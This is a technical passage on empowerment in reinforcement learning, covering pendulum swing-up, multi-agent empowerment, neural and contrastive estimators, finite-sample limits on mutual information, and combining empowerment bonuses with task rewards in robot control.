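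It is less clear why a greedy agent that looks half a second ahead reaches the top. Unlike an agent in a maze, which can stop at the best cell nearby, a moving pendulum can't stay where it is. Salge and colleagues observed that it sometimes passes through states of lower empowerment because every available next state is worse than the current one. In their pendulum, this motion happened to lead to regions of higher empowerment. In 2013 they considered it an open question under what conditions local steps succeed.

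### Planning with empowerment

In the Gaussian method described so far, the probing sequences vary around zero action, and a separate rule picks the action to carry out. That rule often follows the slope of the empowerment map, which requires second derivatives of the dynamics. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) allows the probing sequences to have a nonzero average.

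Their framework builds on model predictive control, in which a controller simulates many candidate plans, scores them, improves the best, carries out the first action and plans again. Each plan is a mean action sequence ā, and the probing now varies around that plan:

$$\mathcal{E}_K(s,\bar a)=\max_{\Sigma}\ \tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\tfrac1N F(\bar a)\,\Sigma\,F(\bar a)^{\top}\Big)$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the probing sequences, subject to the power limit, and F(ā) is the sensitivity matrix along the planned trajectory. A fixed plan carries no information by itself, but the pendulum is more sensitive along some trajectories than others, so the controller searches for a plan that follows a sensitive one. The search requires only first derivatives. Unlike empowerment as originally defined, the resulting score depends on the plan as well as the state. The controller can add this score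 to a task reward for the same plan.

Chung and colleagues tested this on three pendulum systems that start hanging down. The task reward was 1 when the pole was within 0.1 radians of upright and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, the controller failed on every system. The table gives the share of time spent near upright after the swing-up phase, averaged over ten runs, first for empowerment alone and then for empowerment with the reward:

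| Search method | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50% → 95% | 22% → 79% | 0% → 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49% → 78% | 81% → 100% | 0% → 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59% → 100% | 76% → 99% | 3% → 46% |
| Path integral control | 23% → 93% | 24% → 60% | 0% → 0% |

In the combined objective, Chung and colleagues multiplied empowerment by only 0.0001. Even this small weight can be enough to rank plans that never reach the upright zone, because they all have the same task reward. Once a plan reaches the zone, the task reward dominates and favours keeping the pole there. On the double pendulum, neither objective worked alone, and the combination worked with only two of the four search methods.

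These tests rewarded a position that empowerment already favours, so they don't show what happens when reward and empowerment conflict. A reward that rose with the height of the pole might also have removed much of the difficulty. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that a well-designed task objective often needs fewer simulated plans than empowerment does. They also found that their method was very sensitive to the horizon and that longer horizons were not reliably better.

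In one test, Chung and colleagues gave a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, no task reward. After a fall, it got up and settled in a crouch. They were surprised that the crouch had higher empowerment than standing straight.

### Several agents at once

When agents share an environment, one agent's actions can disturb another's channel. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) adds the effects of the other agents' probing to each agent's noise. The agents take turns solving their own water-filling problems against this noise until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its probing distribution alone.

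They first connected the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to reach the top while the tendon held the weaker one back. With motors of similar strength, both could get upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum got upright at torques that had previously been too weak.

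Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, the flock converged on one heading and each agent gradually lost control over its own direction. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The sensors in both experiments registered only the agent's own angle. Shah and colleagues expect other sensors to produce different group behaviour.

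### Does balancing emerge?

Jung and colleagues present balancing as a by-product of a generic rule. They didn't tell their agent to balance, but they chose its settings with that result in mind. They say that the noise, time step and horizon depend on one another, and that they knew no better way to set them for each task than trial and error. They used the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect.

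Salge and colleagues report that with some other time steps and power limits, the pendulum oscillates or comes to rest at the bottom. At high power, a ridge of high empowerment appears around the hanging position, for the same reason that the ranking reversed in the singular-value example. An agent with a strong motor can reach what it needs from the bottom, so it gains less from the sensitive position at the top.

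The choice of state variables also affects empowerment. Adding the same noise to angle and angular velocity treats 0.1 radians and 0.1 radians per second as equally hard to detect. Recording the angle in degrees while leaving the noise at 0.1 would make the sensor 57 times as precise about angle, which would change the singular values even though the pendulum is the same. In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) argue that any objective based on mutual information inherits a bias from the variables its designer picks. They propose maximising the growth rate of small disturbances along a planned trajectory, which removes the choice of variables. Their controller still requires a horizon and a penalty on control effort.

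Two of Jung and colleagues' tasks contain more direct hints. An acrobot can't hold a handstand using only full torque in either direction, so they gave it a third action, a balancing controller designed for that position. In the bicycle task, they defined a fallen bicycle as a state that no action can change, which gives it zero empowerment. That is a reasonable description of a fall, but it also gives an agent that maximises empowerment a reason to avoid falling.

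Even so, these settings contain much less information about the task than a reward for being upright would. Sampling, the Gaussian approximation and the neural-network method in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) all lead to a swing-up. The hopper's crouch is also hard to explain as something its designers put in. Balancing seems to follow from the dynamics when the motor is weak, the sensor is noisy and the horizon is suitable. Daubt and Redder suggest a way to choose the horizon without looking at the resulting behaviour. For a moving robot, they start from the longest time it could need to stop.

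Maximising empowerment won't keep the pole at a slant, whatever the horizon. Jung and colleagues concede that empowerment would fail at this task, but they call the task unnatural and describe all of their own tasks as problems of survival. Whether a slanted pole is a natural goal depends on what the pole is for, which the equations of motion don't specify.

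## Estimating empowerment from samples with neural networks

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a table of outcome probabilities, and the Gaussian method needs derivatives of the dynamics. An agent that sees the world through a camera usually has neither. Even a black-and-white image of only 20 × 20 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ values, too many to list in a table. But the agent can collect samples, each recording that it started in state s, carried out the action sequence a and ended in state s'.

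*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) estimates empowerment from samples by training a neural network as the inverse model q(a|s,s'). If the network can tell many different action sequences apart by their results, the agent has a lot of influence over its environment.

### The lower bound

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also write it as the uncertainty about the actions that disappears when somebody sees the outcome:

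$$I(A;S'|s)=H(A|s)-H(A|S',s)$$

The first term is the entropy of the source distribution w, which the agent chose itself. The second depends on the true posterior p(a|s,s'), the probability that sequence a was the one that led to s'. Calculating this posterior would require the transition probabilities of every sequence, so the inverse model q takes its place. To see what the replacement costs, we write the mutual information as an average over samples, then multiply and divide by q inside the logarithm:

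$$I(A;S'|s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(a|s,s')}{w(a|s)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{q(a|s,s')}{w(a|s)}\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(a|s,s')}{q(a|s,s')}\Big]$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, averaged over outcomes. It measures how badly q stands in for p. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 and therefore

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p\ln\frac{q}{p}\le\sum_a p\Big(\frac{q}{p}-1\Big)=1-1=0$$

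Dropping the term leaves a lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov introduced in 2003:

$$I(A;S'|s)\ \ge\ H(A|s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a|s,s')\big]$$

The two sides are equal when q is the true posterior. (*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* prints this inequality reversed.) The agent doesn't need the transition probabilities, because it can estimate the average from samples of the environment.

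In the grid-world section, the noisy agent's action A always leads to state 1, and its action B leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the agent uses both actions equally often, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. The true posterior after state 1 is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. An inverse model that assigns each action a probability of 0.5 after state 1, and assigns B a probability of 1 after state 2, gives a bound of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 bits. If the model instead assigned B a probability of only 0.1 after state 2, the bound would fall to −0.58 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

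### Two alternating updates

Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving q and improving w. The entropy H(A|s) doesn't depend on q, so the best q is the one that assigns the highest average log-probability to the actions the agent took. This is maximum likelihood, the usual method of supervised learning, with s and s' as the input and a as the label. The network predicts the first action, then uses each action to help predict the next, so the computation grows in proportion to K.

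Inferring the action from two successive states can also be easier than predicting the next state. In Belikov's grid world example, only one action explains a move between two neighbouring cells, but an agent in the central cell has four possible next states. A forward model whose predicted distribution can have only one peak would place it somewhere between them.

For the source update, q stays fixed. Each sequence gets a score

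$$u(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(s'|s,a)}\big[\ln q(a|s,s')\big]$$

which is near zero if its outcomes identify it and very negative if they don't. The new w maximises

$$\sum_a w(a|s)\Big[u(s,a)-\tfrac1\beta\ln w(a|s)\Big]$$

With β = 1 this is the lower bound itself. Mohamed and Rezende added the temperature parameter β because they limit the entropy of w. Without a limit the problem can have no solution, as when the variance of a Gaussian source grows forever. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives

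$$w(a|s)=\frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a e^{\beta u(s,a)}$$

The source thus prefers sequences that q can recognise from their results.

### Empowerment as log Z

Taking the logarithm of the new w gives ln w = βu − ln Z. Put into the objective, this turns the square bracket into (1/β) ln Z(s) for every sequence. The average is therefore the same number:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s)=\tfrac1\beta\ln Z(s)$$

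Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

From the end of the five-cell corridor with K = 2, five sequences lead to cell 1, three to cell 2 and one to cell 3. An exact inverse model gives a probability of 1/5 to each sequence that leads to cell 1, 1/3 to each that leads to cell 2, and 1 to the one that leads to cell 3. With β = 1, Z is 5 × 1/5 + 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 3. Each reachable cell contributes 1 to Z, however many sequences lead to it, so log₂ Z is 1.58 bits, the same as from counting cells.

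This works only with β = 1. With β = 0.5, the formula would give 4.63 bits for the same cell, more than the maximum of 3.17 bits for nine sequences. With β = 2, it would give 0.31 bits. A β below 1 counts the source's entropy more than once, so the result is no longer a lower bound.

The tabular algorithm follows from the same update. If q is the exact posterior, Bayes' rule gives q = w(a|s)p(s'|s,a)/p(s'|s), and with β = 1 the update becomes

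$$w_{\text{new}}(a|s)\ \propto\ w(a|s)\,\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\ln\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{p(s'|s)}\Big]\Big)$$

which is the Blahut–Arimoto update. For the noisy agent, e^u is 2/3 = 0.667 for A and √(1/3) = 0.577 for B, the same numbers as in its first round. The neural method replaces the exact posterior with a fitted one and the exact average with samples.

Z still contains a sum over all |A|^K sequences. To avoid it, Mohamed and Rezende train two more networks. One, h(a|s), is a proper probability distribution over sequences that approximates w. The other, Φ(s), outputs a single number for each state. They adjust both to minimise

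$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\ln q(a|s,s')-\ln h(a|s)-\Phi(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The exact solution satisfies βu(s,a) = ln w(a|s) + ln Z(s). Since the probabilities in h must sum to 1, h can't absorb the normaliser, so Φ(s) has to learn ln Z(s). After training, Φ(s)/β approximates empowerment and can be computed in one pass through a network. This estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because a squared-error fit can be too high or too low.

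### Experiments from images

The first test used three small worlds with at most 400 states: a large room, a cross-shaped room and two connected rooms. The agent had five actions and a horizon of K = 5, and its only input was a 20 × 20 pixel image. For comparison, Mohamed and Rezende calculated exact empowerment with Blahut–Arimoto. The estimated and exact maps both peaked at the centre of the large room, at the centre of the cross and, in the third world, near the doors.

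In the two connected rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. A fitted straight line would have an R² of 1.00, so this R² presumably measures how close the estimates were to the exact values. If so, the network ranked the cells almost perfectly but got the scale or the zero point slightly wrong. This wouldn't affect an agent that simply moves to the highest value. But when empowerment is added to a reward, an error of scale has the same effect as changing the regularisation weight λ.

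Exact computation was out of reach in the other worlds, so the evidence there consists of maps and behaviour:

- **Boxes.** The maps had the same pattern as in the earlier grid worlds with a fixed or pushable box, but nobody had to decide whether the agent senses the box, because the box was in the image.
- **A key and a door.** Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that it opened.
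- **Lava.** In a maze that was slowly filling with lava, the agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor and stayed safe behind it.
- **A predator.** In a three-dimensional physics simulation with continuous forces as actions, the agent learned to escape from a pursuing sphere.

Lava reset the agent, and the predator sent it to a random place. Such resets lower empowerment. As with the fallen bicycle, the designers' choice of what happens after a failure therefore helps explain why the agent avoided the lava and the predator.

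The agent chose its actions by the same greedy rule as in the pendulum experiments. Estimating Φ requires no model of the world, but this rule requires knowing where each action would lead. Mohamed and Rezende mention other options, including planning further ahead, using empowerment as the potential in reward shaping, and acting according to the source distribution. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) compared the last option with seeking out empowered states. Schneider and colleagues pre-trained one group of agents with each method in a grid world, then trained them to reach each possible goal. Both groups learned faster than agents without pre-training, and the group that had sought empowered states learned fastest. Schneider and colleagues used exact empowerment values and left efficient estimation in larger worlds to future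 work.

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) offers another way to train the source. When all samples come from past behaviour, the gradient for w reflects its entropy but not how different actions would change the outcomes. Maximising the bound then just makes w more random, which is why Mohamed and Rezende had to limit its entropy. The 2017 method calculates gradients through a differentiable model of the dynamics, so if the source becomes too random for q to decode, the loss from worse decoding cancels the gain in entropy. With a learned model, the method trained a simulated two-legged robot to balance. It also controlled four balls in a box, each with 40 laser range readings. The balls avoided the walls and collisions but stayed fairly close together, because the readings change more when another ball is near.

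### Skills in place of action sequences

The inverse model can guess something other than a sequence of actions. Gregor and colleagues give the agent a set of skills, which they call options. Each skill z is a policy π(a|s,z) that reacts to what the agent observes and eventually stops. The method maximises the same bound with z in place of a:

$$I(Z;S_f|s_0)\ \ge\ H(Z|s_0)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z|s_0,s_f)\big]$$

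The agent picks a skill z in state s₀, follows it to a final state s_f and receives the reward log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀). Here p is the probability of picking z in s₀, and q estimates the probability of z given both s₀ and s_f. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this reward to train skills whose final states identify them. In a grid world where a random push followed one step in five, the agent learned 30 skills that each led to a different area.

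This gives the agent feedback, which fixed sequences lack, but it also caps the estimate. Thirty skills can't convey more than log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits, even in a state from which the agent could reach a thousand places. The estimate also depends on what the agent has learned so far, which empowerment by definition does not. Gregor and colleagues defend this dependence by arguing that a possibility is of no use to an agent that can't learn to realise it.

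Later methods changed the objective further. *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), a 2018 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, picks skills with equal probability and trains q to identify the skill from every state it visits. It also rewards random actions within each skill. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) reproduced DIAYN with 50 skills. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it found several ways of hopping and balancing. On Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, no skill produced useful movement. The robot held static poses, some of them on its back, even though the low error of q suggested that training had succeeded.

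Half Cheetah's state has 17 dimensions, so 50 poses are easy to tell apart, and falling over doesn't end the episode. Božić and colleagues attribute the failure partly to DIAYN never switching skills during an episode. If a new skill had to start while the robot was lying on its back, all skills would look much the same from there and earn little reward. DIAYN measures how many distinguishable states the skills occupy, whereas empowerment measures how much the agent could still do from a given state, which is very little for a robot that can't get up.

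### Contrastive estimates

A contrastive estimate trains a network f(a,s') to pick the true action for an outcome from a line-up of N candidates. The other N − 1 are actions that didn't produce this outcome. The bound is

$$I(A;S'|s)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\log\frac{e^{f(a,s')}}{\tfrac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(a_j,s')}}\Bigg]$$

Training maximises the true action's share of the total score. The network can output any number, so it doesn't have to represent a probability distribution over action sequences. But even a perfect choice among N candidates conveys only log₂ N bits, so 128 candidates cap the estimate at 7 bits. By default, the method also doesn't maximise over w, so it estimates the effective empowerment of whatever policy produced the data.

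The related Donsker–Varadhan bound, which a method called MINE uses, has no such ceiling. It contains the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and a few rare samples can dominate that average. Most batches contain none of them, so the estimates vary greatly from batch to batch.

### A learned Gaussian channel

Another approach keeps the water-filling formula from the pendulum section and learns the sensitivity matrix. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* calls its version Latent-GCE. One network encodes observations as vectors f(s), another encodes action sequences as vectors g(a), and a third outputs a matrix G for each starting state, such that

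$$f(s_{t+K})\approx G\big(f(s_t)\big)\,g(a)$$

Training minimises this prediction error together with the error in reconstructing the original observations and actions from their codes. The method then calculates the capacity of the learned linear channel exactly, without an inverse model or a source network.

The calculation is exact for the learned channel, but that channel may differ from the real one, so the result can be higher or lower than the true empowerment. The noise and the power limit also apply to the encoded vectors, whose size is learned and can differ between training runs, so values from two runs may not be on the same scale.

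In the experiments, Latent-GCE, Mohamed and Rezende's method and the 2017 method all brought a ball to the centre of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum. When the input was a pair of 64 × 64 images, Latent-GCE swung the pendulum up, while Mohamed and Rezende's method did not give the upright position a high empowerment value. The 2017 method had swung up a pendulum reliably in its own paper, but there it used the exact equations of motion. A method that works well in mazes can evidently still estimate empowerment poorly in a physical system, even one with only two state variables.

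### When the inverse model is weak

The variational bound falls short of the true information by the Kullback–Leibler term, so a poor inverse model leads to an underestimate. Suppose an agent on a long line steps left or right twice. It can end two steps to the left, two steps to the right or back at the start, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Now suppose the inverse model q predicts each action independently. If the agent ends back at the start, its steps must have been left–right or right–left, each with probability 1/2. But q can't represent the fact that the steps were opposite, so it assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations.

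If we start with all four sequences equally likely and apply the updates, the estimate settles at 1.32 bits. The source returns to the start only 20% of the time, compared with a third at the true optimum, because q decodes that outcome poorly, even though it is just as reachable as the others. Mohamed and Rezende's network avoids this mistake because it predicts each action given the previous one, but other patterns can still be too complicated for it.

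The estimate can understate empowerment more in some states than in others, whereas a uniform understatement would do no harm. There are more possible outcomes to decode beside a movable box than in an empty corner, so the estimate may be worst where empowerment is highest. An agent that uses the estimate as a reward will then prefer places where q is easy to fit.

Unfamiliar places have the same disadvantage. Božić and colleagues repeat a calculation by Víctor Campos and colleagues for N equally likely skills. The reward is log N in a state where q identifies the skill with certainty, and zero in a state absent from q's training data, where q can do no better than assign each skill a probability of 1/N. The agent therefore earns more by returning to known states than by finding new ones. Campos and colleagues saw agents of this kind fail to leave the first room of a maze. Božić and colleagues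 reply that empowerment was never meant to reward novelty and that an agent should be indifferent to states where it doesn't yet know its influence. That may be faithful to the principle, but a low estimate in such a state reflects missing data and doesn't show how much the agent could do there.

### What finite samples can prove

More data and larger networks reduce these errors, but the number of samples still limits how much mutual information any method can guarantee. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples of two variables and returns a lower bound that holds with 99% probability for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method will almost always return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true mutual information is. With a million samples, it can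 guarantee no more than 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

The reason resembles the birthday paradox. If a thousand random draws are all different, they might come from an infinite set, but a set of ten million equally likely values would also usually produce no repeats. A method that avoids overestimating entropy therefore can't report more than log₂ 10,000,000, or about 23 bits. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to its estimate.

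Empowerment in Mohamed and Rezende's grid worlds is well below this limit. A sequence of five actions, each chosen from five options, carries at most 11.6 bits, and even 50 samples allow for 18 bits. A sequence of 50 actions could carry 116 bits, which would take more than 10¹⁶ samples to certify.

McAllester and Stratos also compared estimators on pairs of Gaussian variables whose mutual information they knew. Each estimator received 128 samples per training step, and they tuned its settings to come as close as possible to the truth. The values are in nats:

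| True information | Contrastive | Donsker–Varadhan | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 10.27 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 61.96 | 104.18 |

The contrastive estimate stops at ln 128 = 4.85. The last column shows the method proposed by McAllester and Stratos, which fits one model to a variable by itself and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but it was accurate here.

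An agent that draws its own actions already knows the entropy of the distribution it draws from, so it has to estimate only H(A|S',s). The inverse model's average loss on fresh samples is an upper bound on this conditional entropy, up to a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of N. If no single loss can exceed 20 nats, 10,000 fresh samples are enough to estimate the expected loss to within 0.27 nats with 95% confidence. Subtracting the result from the known entropy gives a valid lower bound on the mutual information. This bound can be larger than 2 ln N + 5 because the theorem applies only to methods that know nothing about either variable. The guarantee holds for the average over the sampled states, so comparing individual states would require many samples from each.

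### Estimates from recorded data

Someone who has only recordings of another agent doesn't know the source distribution or which skill the agent was following. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They also object that many earlier estimators measure only the information under the current policy, which may be far below the maximum.

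Their method trains 50 skills that nobody has to carry out. For each skill z, a network learns the occupancy p^z(s⁺|s,a), the probability of finding the agent in state s⁺ after a random number of steps. Occupancies satisfy

$$p^z(s^+|s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}(s^+=s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[p^z(s^+|s')\big]$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if s⁺ is the current state and 0 otherwise. Single recorded steps from s to s' are enough to train the network on this equation, whatever policy produced them. The method then adjusts the skills to maximise the mutual information between z and s⁺, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The information that the skills reach at the end is the estimate.

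Without noise, 50 skills that follow slightly different paths would count as fully distinct, as with the noiseless pendulum. Garg and colleagues therefore add a little noise to every action so that nearby paths overlap. Their empowerment estimate peaks at the corridor junctions in one maze and collapses in another at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random place. When a simulated four-legged robot plays with a ball, the estimate rises as the robot approaches the ball and drops when it kicks the ball away.

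They also adapted older estimators to recorded data. A skill-based estimator gave its maximum value, log N, almost everywhere, a contrastive one captured only the coarse trends, and one based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound gave practically unbounded estimates. These methods were designed for agents that keep collecting new data, which would correct some of the estimators' errors.

The new estimate still cannot exceed log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. It also isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, because Garg and colleagues calculate the information from future states that their own occupancy model generates, and an error in that model could make the estimate too high. They couldn't compute exact values in these environments, so they judged the maps by whether the peaks were where expected.

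## Robot control: adding empowerment to a known reward

In robot control, the reward is usually known, such as the distance a robot walks. But early in training, the robot falls over or misses its target whatever it tries, so it learns little from the reward. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, hypothesised that empowerment would help most in this phase. They worked out the mathematics of combining empowerment with reward and tested the method on simulated robots.

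### An action bonus and a state bonus

An agent can choose actions that can be identified from their effects, or it can seek out states of high empowerment. Suppose a robot stands at a crossroads with four exits. If we reward it for identifiable actions, it earns 2 bits only if it uses all four exits equally often, whereas if we reward it for being in an empowered state, it earns 2 bits even if it always takes the same exit.

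Leibfried and colleagues give an objective for each. They weight reward and empowerment separately, but only the ratio matters, so one regularisation weight λ is enough. With the action bonus, the agent maximises

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\ln\frac{q(a_t|s_t,s_{t+1})}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}\Big)\Big]$$

where q is the exact inverse model of π and therefore changes whenever π does. Because the sum runs over time, the agent also has a reason to reach places where its later actions will be identifiable.

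For the state bonus, a separate policy π_E first learns to maximise the same objective without any reward. The information that π_E would generate in a state then becomes the bonus for visiting it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,I_{\pi_E}(A;S'|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

This bonus doesn't depend on π, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the sum. The bonus can be slightly lower than one-step empowerment, because π_E plans ahead and may give up some information now for more later.

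### The combined Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning algorithms build on Bellman's equation, in which the value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\big(R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')]\big)$$

With the action bonus, the agent chooses a distribution over actions instead of a single action, and the equation becomes

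$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi,\,q}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\lambda\ln\frac{q(a|s,s')}{\pi(a|s)}+\gamma V^*(s')\Big]\Big)$$

We can maximise over q as well because the variational bound is highest when q is the exact inverse model. To find the best policy, hold q fixed and collect everything that doesn't contain π into a score for each action:

$$u(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\lambda\ln q(a|s,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

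The agent then has to maximise the average of u(s,a) − λ ln π(a|s), which has the same form as the source update in the variational method. The solution is a softmax policy, and putting that policy back into the equation gives the value:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{e^{u(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{\tilde a}e^{u(s,\tilde a)/\lambda}},\qquad V^*(s)=\lambda\ln\sum_a e^{u(s,a)/\lambda}$$

As λ approaches zero, the highest score dominates the sum and the equation reduces to Bellman's original. With no reward and γ = 0, the value is λ times one-step empowerment.

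These formulas use natural logarithms, so λ is an amount of reward per nat. To use bits, we can replace e with 2 throughout. Suppose two actions earn 1.0 and 0.8, lead to different states of equal value, and λ is 0.1 per bit. The scores divided by λ then differ by 2, so the agent takes the better action 2² = 4 times as often. It earns 0.96 on average instead of 1.0, but its choices convey 0.72 bits, which adds 0.07 and brings the total to 1.03. A state bonus wouldn't cause this mixing, because the agent would receive it whichever action it took.

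### Two nested loops

The best policy depends on q, which in turn depends on the policy, so Leibfried and colleagues use two loops. The inner loop keeps the current values V fixed and, in each state, alternates between computing the exact inverse model for the current policy and the softmax policy for that inverse model. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with reward and future value added to the exponent. After M rounds, the remaining gap to the best result is at most proportional to 1/M.

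The outer loop then updates the value of every state with the inner loop's result and starts again. Each update shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, because an error in the value of a next state counts only after multiplication by γ. If all values start at zero, the largest error after i updates is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^i}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max|R|+\lambda\ln|\mathcal{A}|\Big)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. With rewards of at most 2, nine actions, λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, 222 updates bring every value within 0.001 of the truth.

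The theorems show that, if rewards are bounded, exactly one set of values satisfies the combined equation and the outer loop converges to it. There may still be more than one optimal policy. If two buttons have the same reward and the same effect, the agent can divide its presses between them in any proportion without changing the value.

### Single steps summed over time

The action bonus covers only one step, while empowerment usually covers K actions. Leibfried and colleagues argue that the sum over time makes up for this, since it gives high values to states from which the agent can reach many others.

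In the five-cell corridor, for example, cell 2 and the middle cell have the same one-step empowerment, but solving the combined equation without reward for γ = 0.9 gives values of 13.81 bits for cell 1, 14.57 for cell 2 and 14.76 for the middle cell. The middle cell's value is higher than cell 2's because an agent that starts there spends less of its later time against a wall, where the bonus is lower.

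The sum differs from K-step empowerment, though. For a policy that depends only on the current state, the undiscounted sum over K steps equals the directed information from actions to states. In a deterministic world, the maximum of this sum is the logarithm of the number of different paths, whereas K-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states where those paths end.

Counting paths has the advantage that it still distinguishes between cells at long horizons. Four-step empowerment is the same everywhere in the corridor, but the summed values differ even as γ approaches 1, where the middle cell's value is 1 bit higher than the values at the ends. The disadvantage is that two routes to the same place count as two outcomes.

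### Comparison with an entropy bonus

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already reward varied behaviour. Soft actor-critic (SAC), widely used for robot control, does this through entropy regularisation, which adds λH(π) to the reward, where H(π) is the entropy of the policy's action choice in the current state. Leibfried and colleagues recover this entropy bonus, up to a constant, by replacing the inverse model with a uniform distribution over actions, which does not depend on the actions' results. The empowerment and entropy bonuses differ by the uncertainty about the action that remains once its result is known.

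If four actions all lead to the same next state, the entropy bonus can reach 2 bits, but empowerment is zero because seeing the next state does not reduce uncertainty about the action. An entropy bonus would therefore favour a room with four buttons that do nothing over a room with two working ones, which offers only 1 bit, while empowerment would favour the working buttons. If the next state always reveals the action, no uncertainty remains and the two bonuses are equal.

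Robot simulators are close to this last case. They add no noise, and even a small change in a motor's torque usually changes the joint velocities one step later. With a finite set of torques, the action bonus would then equal the entropy bonus. With continuous torques, the action bonus depends on the noise level in the transition model. Leibfried and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of their transition model at 0.00001 for every state variable. With so little noise, the action bonus is roughly the entropy of the policy plus a term for how strongly torques affect the next state.

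Empowerment adds only that extra term to entropy here, and the term may not distinguish good states from bad ones very well. A robot lying on its back can still move its joints, and the torque can still be inferred from each movement. Leibfried and colleagues also limited how certain the inverse model could be, to keep training stable. In states where an accurate inverse model reaches this limit, the extra term is about the same, so the agent is in effect maximising entropy.

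### How a bonus can change the best policy

Suppose a robot can work in either of two places. In the first, it gets a reward of 1.0 per step but has no influence on what happens next, so its empowerment is 0 bits. In the second, it gets 0.8 per step and has 2 bits of empowerment. If empowerment is added to the reward with weight λ, the places are worth 1.0 and 0.8 + 2λ per step, which are equal at λ = 0.1. For any larger λ, the best policy is to work in the second place, even though the reward there is 20% lower.

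Unlike potential-based shaping, an empowerment bonus that the agent collects at every step can change which policy is optimal. If the reward expresses exactly what people want, the changed policy is worse. The bonus is then worth having only if it speeds up learning enough to compensate, or if its weight falls during training. Leibfried and colleagues recommend research into such schedules but used a constant weight. If the reward leaves out something people want, the changed policy may be better, but that depends on whether the missing part happens to correlate with empowerment.

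### From a grid world to simulated robots

Leibfried and colleagues first ran their two loops on a 16 × 16 grid. The agent could move in eight directions or stay, and it received a reward of 2 for reaching a goal in the lower left. With reward alone, the values were highest near the goal. With empowerment alone, they were highest in the upper right, where many other cells were within reach, and low near corners and dead ends. Mixtures of the two gave intermediate values.

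In another grid, reaching the goal ended the episode, and the agent's moves went as intended only 20% of the time. Empowerment was low at the goal because an agent can't influence anything after the episode ends. Reward and empowerment conflict in this way in any task that ends on success or requires entering a dead end.

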